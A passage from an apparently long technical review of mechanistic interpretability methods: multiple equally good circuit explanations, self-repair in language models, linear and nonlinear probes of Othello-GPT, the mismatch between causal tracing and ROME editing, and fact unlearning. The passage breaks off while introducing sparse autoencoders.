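Training mattered less. Continuing it until the error was extremely small only slightly reduced the number of formulas that aligned. Adding noise to the inputs nearly halved the average number of perfect circuits, from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Some untrained networks with random weights happened to compute a logic function, and they also had several explanations. Training cannot have produced those alternatives, though they are not necessarily false, since the networks do compute the function.

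Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all its circuits, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect ones.

### Tests that are too weak

Some of these ties arise because the test is too lenient. In one circuit of the second XOR network, a first-layer neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. To read this neuron as a logic gate, the researcher has to divide its activations into "0" and "1". Dividing them at −0.003 makes it a "not both" gate, while dividing them at 0.321 makes it a "neither" gate. Half of this circuit's 24 interpretations use the first division and half use the second. The ambiguity arises because the neuron distinguishes three cases, but the researcher has to fit them into two values.

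Circuit error is also a weak test because it ignores what happens when someone intervenes. In the earlier two-unit system, either unit was enough to produce the output. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn ruled out two perfect circuits, one per intervention, and left only the circuit with both units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that extra interventions can never enlarge the set of perfect explanations, as long as at least one candidate is correct on every question.

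That system also had real overdetermination, which a stronger test would reveal but not remove. Neurons 1 and 3 of the XOR network may be a similar case, since both indicate whether any input is on. If a stronger test leaves an explanation that includes both pathways, the earlier disagreement was evidence about the network.

### Redundancy in language models

Evidence of redundancy in language models first came from ablations that did less damage than expected. Researchers found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which became active when they ablated the heads that normally supplied the answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) later found something similar in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured a layer's importance in two ways: how much it directly added to the score of the model's top answer, and how far that score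 fell when they ablated the layer.

Ablating a layer should do at least as much damage as removing its direct contribution, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more, which partly made up for the loss. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, might have explained this compensation, but DeepMind had trained the model without it.

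Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components are backups. They studied true-or-false judgements in four language models, each with one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct answer:

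contribution = constant + γλ.

If a unit were a backup that switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would plot as a flat line with a bend. For 68 of the 81 units tested, the contribution instead had a reliable slope, and lines fitted to three values of λ predicted intermediate values fairly well. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the unit opposed the main signal even in the intact model. On this account, ablation mostly removes this opposition rather than activating a second pathway to the answer, so self-repair is weaker evidence of overdetermination than it first appeared. The study covers only one kind of task, although seven attention heads in GPT-2 Small showed the same pattern on another.

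That other task is indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do this task while sharing as few connections as possible. They found two that were always right with the rest of the network set to zero and that shared only 96 of their 2,351 connections. They conclude that both circuits are active when the model runs normally.

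Their own figures make this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, although about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent pathway, accuracy should have held up. The choice of ablation also matters. When they repeated another search method with different settings, the resulting circuits shared 4% of their connections if they set the removed parts to zero, and 29% if they used activations from other inputs.

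Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of real redundancy. Cutting any one of three connections in the full model left accuracy above 99%, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. Something evidently compensates for a single cut, but it isn't clear what, because the three connections lie along one path.

Different circuits can also reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open language models. They used common words to find some circuits and rare words to find others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences apparently arose because the search method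 was selecting among connections that hardly mattered.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found alternatives of another kind. He patched groups of 12 neurons to change a model's answer, such as from "Scar" to "Simba" in a riddle about *The Lion King*, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so when the original answer had only a small lead over the new one, many small subsets could change the answer, even without a duplicated pathway in the model.

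### Replies and their costs

One reply is to accept any explanation that predicts what the network does and lets people control it, which means giving up the claim to have found how the network works. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison fits the two short XOR formulas, but not circuits that agree on ordinary inputs and differ under intervention, because someone who edits the network will need to know which circuit is right.

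Preferring the simplest explanation preserves that claim, but often several explanations are equally simple, as Méloux and colleagues found for their networks. The simplest explanation can also be wrong. In the two-unit system, only the larger circuit correctly predicted every intervention, and choosing a smaller one would have hidden the redundancy.

A third option is to restrict the map between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why some restriction is necessary. It proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it. A complicated enough map can then read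 any variable from the activation and write back an activation that produces the required output.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps to align a simple algorithm for indirect object identification with Pythia models. They reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, IIA on the largest model they tested came close to 100% only after the model had been trained.

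Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore excludes some empty explanations, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known exception to this assumption for causal variables in pretrained language models, but describes one in small recurrent networks. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues found many alignments even under the stricter rule of matching variables only to whole neurons.

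Researchers can also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, because a single test can mislead. Yavuz found that in a small model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions also had almost no effect, so they probably carried nothing specific to the question. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, similarly found that ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLPs did about as much damage as ablating another task's circuit. However, nobody knows when to stop testing, and a strict enough set of tests may reject every explanation simple enough to understand.

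The last reply is to avoid choosing an explanation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always do and 1 if they do so as often as expected by chance.

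Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using six known algorithms. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different algorithms that both sorted the list averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting algorithm and a counting one averaged 0.01. The method can show that two networks probably work alike, but not how they work. The result also depends on the chosen level of detail. Making the variants requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so the original problem returns if several circuits are equally good.

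## Linear and nonlinear probes of a network that plays Othello

The networks in the last three sections compute functions with short definitions. Othello is a larger test, but researchers still know the right answer because a simple program can work out the board position from the moves. Linear and nonlinear probes led to different conclusions about how a network called Othello-GPT stores that position, largely because of the labels researchers had trained the probes to predict.

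### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same player. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show who owns each square.

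Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as E3, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board, and learned to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that open with C5 (a quarter of all possible games), still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

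The network might work out the board position and derive the legal moves from it, or it might rely on a long list of statistical associations between moves.

### Probing for black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes used weighted sums of an activation's 512 entries, and the nonlinear probes were small networks with one hidden layer. At the best layer, the linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time and the nonlinear ones 1.7%.

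A flexible probe can learn to compute a property that the network never computed. To check for this, Li and colleagues also probed an untrained network with random weights, where the best error rates were 26.7% for linear probes and 25.4% for nonlinear ones. The extra flexibility barely helped on the untrained network, which is good evidence that the trained network had computed the position.

Most of the linear probes' accuracy of about 80% is easy to achieve. About 46% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and picked the colour of the others at random would be right about 73% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, a classifier that is given who played on each square and when but never computes a flip. This classifier was right 80% of the time, while Garg's own linear probe for black, white or empty was right only 74.5%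 of the time, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information. They adjusted its activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different state, and repeated this at each later layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, which the network cannot have seen in training, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

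The results suggested that the network stores the board in a form that linear probes cannot read, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way."

### Probing for mine, yours or empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes did slightly better than the nonlinear probes had done with the old ones:

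| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy | Errors after changing a disc's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% | not reported |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 0.10 |

The last column comes from the same kind of intervention. The average without any change was 2.72 errors. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer, with no need to adjust the activations step by step. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors on average.

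The new labels also pass Garg's stricter test. The baseline without flips reached 81% on them and a linear probe reached 98.6%, so the probe recovered about 92% of what the baseline missed. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of the game, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked there too, as did steering with the probes.

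### Why the change of labels matters

Consider one occupied square. Let m = 1 if its disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if not, and let p = 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc depends on both:

| m (owner) | p (player to move) | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mine) | 1 (black) | black |
| −1 (yours) | 1 (black) | white |
| 1 (mine) | −1 (white) | white |
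| −1 (yours) | −1 (white) | black |

This is the XOR function from the previous section. A linear probe would need a score αm + βp + γ that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0, and adding these gives γ > 0. The two white rows similarly give γ < 0, so no linear probe can work. A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden neurons, because ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

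If the network stores m and p along separate directions, a linear probe will find "mine" but not "black", and a nonlinear probe will find both. If the network had stored colour instead, a linear probe would have found "black" and failed on "mine", so the pattern of successes and failures is evidence about the model.

As Nanda and colleagues say, their results do not contradict the earlier ones. Reading a disc's colour does require a nonlinear probe. But it was a mistake to conclude from this that the network stores the board nonlinearly, because linear probes had failed for only one way of describing the board.

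The interventions could not have exposed this mistake, because the player to move is fixed in any one position. If it is black's turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours". Both interventions therefore targeted the same change, and both succeeded. They showed that the network uses its record of the board, but not whether it records discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

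### A clue that needed a guess

The gap between the two probes, together with the untrained control, showed that the network had information about colour in a form that no weighted sum could extract. But the gap could not identify the missing variable. The network might have combined each square with the move number or with a neighbouring square, or it might have had no simple linear description. Researchers had to guess that the network represented discs as "mine" and "yours", and then test the guess.

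Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A person looking at the board would naturally label the pieces black and white. But the rules for legal moves are the same for both players, so a network that stores whether each piece belongs to the player whose turn it is can use one set of rules for both.

Whether a representation counts as linear depends on the labels. If a network stored the square of a distance, a linear probe would fit the squared distance perfectly but the distance itself poorly. With enough freedom to invent labels, a researcher could make almost any representation look linear. The case for "mine" and "yours" is stronger because one simple relabelling works for all 64 squares. Attention heads provide further evidence that doesn't depend on the probes. Nanda and colleagues found some that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and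 others that attend only to the opponent's.

Even with the right labels, probes based on different descriptions of the network can both be highly accurate. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses a probe that treats squares and ownership as separate concepts and combines them, whereas an ordinary linear probe gives each combination its own unrelated direction. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared the two designs on one layer in *From States to Dynamics*. The tensor product probe was right 99.2% of the time and the linear probe 99.4%, although the tensor product probe had 58% as many parameters.

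### Sparse dictionaries and the same board

A sparse autoencoder might find the network's variables without anyone having to guess the labels first. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 dictionaries on Othello-GPT and scored them against the true board. Both of their measures use the F1 score, which is 1 only if a classifier finds every case and raises no false alarms:

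- Coverage takes each fact about the board, such as "there is a black disc on C3", and finds the single dictionary feature that detects it best. It then averages the F1 scores of these features.
- Reconstruction uses all features that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a given fact. It predicts the fact if any of them is active, and scores the whole predicted board.

| | Coverage | Reconstruction |
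|---|---|---|
| Best dictionary, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best dictionary, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries capture most of the board, but they divide it differently from the probes. A feature may respond to a common arrangement of several discs, including one on C3. The active feature reliably indicates a disc on C3, but it stays inactive when C3 is filled as part of a different arrangement. Several such features together can recover the square even though none of them corresponds to "a disc on C3" alone. Low coverage therefore comes partly from a mismatch between the dictionary's features and the researchers' list of facts, like the mismatch between "black" and "mine". The remaining gap in reconstruction suggests that the dictionaries also lose some information.

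Karvonen and colleagues found that the interpretable features usually described the board relative to the player to move. A dictionary could perhaps have suggested the right labels in 2022, though by 2024 researchers knew what to look for. To keep the choice of labels from affecting their scores, Karvonen and colleagues used only positions in which white was about to move. In those positions "black" always means "yours", and linear probes recovered the colours almost perfectly. Splitting the data by player would also have revealed the missing variable.

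How much of the board a dictionary recovers also depends on its type. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on one layer of Othello-GPT, choosing versions with about 220 active features per activation. The dictionaries' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The network was the same throughout, so this spread comes from the methods.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports no significant differences between the five kinds it tested with the same measures. The two findings may be compatible, because the comparisons differed in method. The 2025 comparison scored each kind at its best sparsity, usually below 150 active features, whereas Cao and colleagues held sparsity roughly constant at a higher level and included kinds that the earlier comparison had not tested.

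### One general rule or many local ones

Accurate probes show that the network represents the state of the board, but not how it computes that state. A person would replay the game, applying the flipping rule after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network cannot do this, because it would need about one layer per move, and it has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. They did find directions that represent which discs the latest move flipped, so the network computes some of the same intermediate facts as a person replaying the game.

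Much of the later evidence suggests that the network uses many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that follows one such rule. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. This is often right, but the neuron doesn't check who owned those discs before the move, so other parts of the network must sometimes correct it.

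Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The researchers then ablated the neurons tied to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, and in 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore describe real causes of the network's predictions, but the network can evidently predict most of these moves in other ways.

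These neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network computes legal moves from the board state. The evidence about how earlier layers compute that state is weaker. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* identifies more general circuits for flipping discs, which their own decision trees can't capture. A mixture of general and local mechanisms seems most likely.

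From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues increasingly often found that the network had computed correct legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Changing the board representation in these positions still changed the predicted moves, leaving only 0.11 errors on average. They suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, which would be a case of overdetermination.

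*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn a new task. When the networks were fine-tuned on small sets of randomly generated outputs, their answers on other games mostly did not follow the structure of the board, although the networks had predicted legal moves almost perfectly. A network can therefore store the board in a form that linear probes read easily, and use it to choose moves, without relying on it for other tasks.

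## Locating a stored fact by tracing, editing and patching

Interventions on Othello-GPT showed that the network uses the board position that probes had found. Researchers often use interventions this way, to check results from other methods. But different interventions can also give conflicting results. The best-known case is about where a language model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

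### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers store every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
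3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one stored activation, at one layer and one token.

The tracing effect of that activation is

P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run).

For a similar prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. An activation that raised it to 0.5 would have an effect of 0.499.

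Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activations just before the answer had large effects, as expected. Surprisingly, so did restoring activations at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

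### Editing a fact

To test this conclusion, Meng and colleagues changed facts by editing the weights of a single MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject goes in, and a vector that contains facts about the subject comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes k from several texts that mention the Space Needle. It then searches for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

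W′ = W + abᵀ, with a and b chosen so that W′k = v.

For any activation x inside the MLP, the edit adds (bᵀx)a to the output, where a is a fixed vector and bᵀx is a single number that depends on x. ROME sets b so that the edit disturbs other subjects as little as possible.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and those around layer 18, close to the traced peak, carried over best to reworded prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

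### Tracing does not predict where edits work

That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a particular fact, an edit to that fact should work better at layers where its tracing effect is large. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success by

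rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer.

For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. The edits worked anyway. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

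| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer probably explains so much of the variation in edit success mainly because edits to the last layer fail. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested, which also left little variation for tracing to predict.

But this ceiling can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning, and changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite noisy input. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% that tracing could have helped explain. Adding the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edited model received noisy input, as in tracing.

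### Where information passes and where an edit can override it

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing measures which activations carry information about the fact as the model processes a prompt, while editing measures where a weight change can alter the answer. The two locations can differ because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 18 together push the output toward "Seattle" by 4 units. An edit at layer 6 that pushes it toward "Paris" by 10 units can change the answer to "Paris", even if layer 6 originally contributed nothing.

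Hase and colleagues also suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 is not good evidence that the model already stored the fact there. The two papers differ on how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that changing the order of layers does little harm, while Hase and colleagues point out that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model.

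Tracing and editing results match more closely on the token than on the layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Tracing, gradient-based attribution and MLP ablation all pointed to the last token of the subject, in early to middle layers. Edits also worked best at that token, but over a wider range of layers than tracing had identified, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits at different layers.

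### Patching along a direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more specific explanation of why edits succeed in unexpected layers. It comes from their study of patching along a direction, which swaps one component of an activation instead of the whole vector. If v is a direction of length 1, s the activation on a source input and t the activation on the input being changed, then

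patched activation = t + (v·s − v·t)v.

Researchers can train v to make the patch change the model's answer as much as possible. If the patch then changes the answer, they may conclude that the model uses v to represent the concept.

A small network shows what can go wrong. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 gives these results:

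| Patched direction | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In normal use, only h₃ carries the number to the output. The value h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The value h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero in normal use. Patching along their sum uses the difference in h₁ to push h₂ to 2, and the output changes exactly as if h₃ had been patched.

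Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name task described earlier, in which the model has to keep track of which name came first. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to play little part in the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where anything over 100% means that it came to prefer the wrong one on average:

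| What the patch swaps | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output is removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model. The residual-stream direction passes both tests. An MLP has many directions that cannot influence its output because its 3,072 internal values feed into only 768 outputs. In the most telling control, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Such a direction can't be evidence of anything the MLP learned.

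A patch has a similar algebraic form to a ROME edit. The patch adds (v·s − v·t)Wv to the MLP's output and the edit adds (bᵀx)a, each of which is a fixed vector multiplied by one number read from the activation. Makelov and colleagues constructed a slightly more general version of the patch that closely matched ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed its disconnected part, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. A ROME edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that never held the fact, which would explain the results of Hase and colleagues. ROME can still be useful as an editing tool, since an edit is meant to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

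### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed the method for training such directions, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see the effect as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues first argue that the test for illusions would reject even h₃, the direction that really carries the number. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1, which raises the output to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, more than h₃ gives. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that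 removing the disconnected part cannot identify the faithful direction in this network.

Their second objection is that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2's preference in this task is much stronger, with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing the log odds by 46.7% lowers those odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer.

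The third objection is stronger. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may do no more than make the model produce "Rome". Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues had done in the experiment on names.

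The two teams disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, their patches produced the intended answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so they also concluded that the MLP carries almost none of this information. The remaining disagreement is partly about the choice of units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the small network's coordinates can turn the misleading direction into the faithful one. They also acknowledge that an MLP could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this unlikely because, by their argument, misleading directions should exist in every MLP that lies between two communicating parts of a model.

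Several results together would be fairly decisive about whether a disputed direction is faithful. A faithful direction should work on facts it wasn't trained on, and other parts of the model should write to it and read from it during normal runs. Its effect should also disappear when random weights replace the model's trained ones.

### Settings that move the answer

Tracing has problems too, because its results depend on how researchers damage the input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. With noise, tracing GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

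They suspect that noise puts the model into unnatural states, the risk Ferrando and colleagues warn of. In the name task, attention heads that normally focus on the right name split their attention almost equally between the two names after noise was added, whereas replacement left their behaviour intact. But noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since replacement gave the sharper one on some arithmetic problems.

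The way of scoring matters too. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last token of the subject by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Damage to the input | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise is used to corrupt the input, changing the score reverses which tokens appear more important. Tracing studies also usually restore several neighbouring MLP layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, restoring three, five or ten layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens rather than adding noise, measuring logit difference rather than probability, and restoring single layers before groups.

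Even the wording of the prompt can move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such traces, reports peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model may well process the three sentences differently, but its weights don't change, so a single traced layer can't be the place where it stores the fact.

The type of ablation affects which circuit a search finds, as in the earlier GPT-2 example, and also affects a given circuit's faithfulness score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that this score changes depending on whether researchers remove components or the connections between them, and on whether they substitute average activations or activations from other inputs.

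These problems probably account for some of the mismatch with editing, since Hase and colleagues traced mainly with noise. But they also found no useful relationship between tracing and editing when they used other window sizes or set activations to zero.

### Erasing a fact

A model edited to answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle" may still store the original answer. This matters for unlearning, which aims to remove information such as private data from a trained model. The fact erasure task in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* measured only whether the right answer became less likely, which an edit can achieve by suppressing the fact without removing it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the layers used to look up a fact instead of those that tracing links to the output, since an attacker might otherwise find another way to extract the fact.

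Testing whether location matters for removal requires knowing where the information is. Comparing localisation methods shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on details of invented people, such as phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let training on text about each group change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

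Leading unlearning methods stopped these models from revealing the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple method to the right weights, it removed the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks. So location does matter for removal, at least when the information has a definite location. Ordinary training does not confine facts to chosen weights, so the benefit may be smaller in other models.

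A location can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that further training substantially changes circuits for skills that depend on attention, so an earlier analysis is a poor guide to what to update. Circuits for facts, which depend more on MLPs, seem more stable. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore treats evidence about location as only one input when choosing which weights to update.

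### Is the fact in several places?

Most of the conflict between tracing and editing arises because tracing tests which layers carry a fact, while editing tests which layers can be changed to alter the model's answer. Both results can be right about the same fact, because a model can carry "Seattle" through one group of layers and still output "Paris" after an edit to another. Artifacts of the methods affect narrower claims. The sharp tracing peak in GPT-2 XL depends heavily on the noise used and on restoring several layers together, and a successful patch inside an MLP may depend on a pathway that the model does not normally use.

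These experiments provide little evidence that models store facts redundantly. Successful edits in many layers show only that a fact could be in any of them. If several layers each held a sufficient copy, restoring one would recover most of the answer, and restoring several together would add little. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several layers together had a larger effect than the sum of restoring each separately. This suggests that neighbouring layers each supply part of the fact, although restoring them together may also help by keeping out more of the noise. Ablating the candidate layers together would test redundancy more directly.

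## Sparse dictionaries trained twice on the same activations

Tracing can locate a fact in a different layer when researchers change how they corrupt the input. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features even when only the random seed changes. Two dictionaries that contain different features can't both be the complete list of features the model uses, and perhaps neither is.

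### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into one strength f for each dictionary feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = σ(W h + b)
ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

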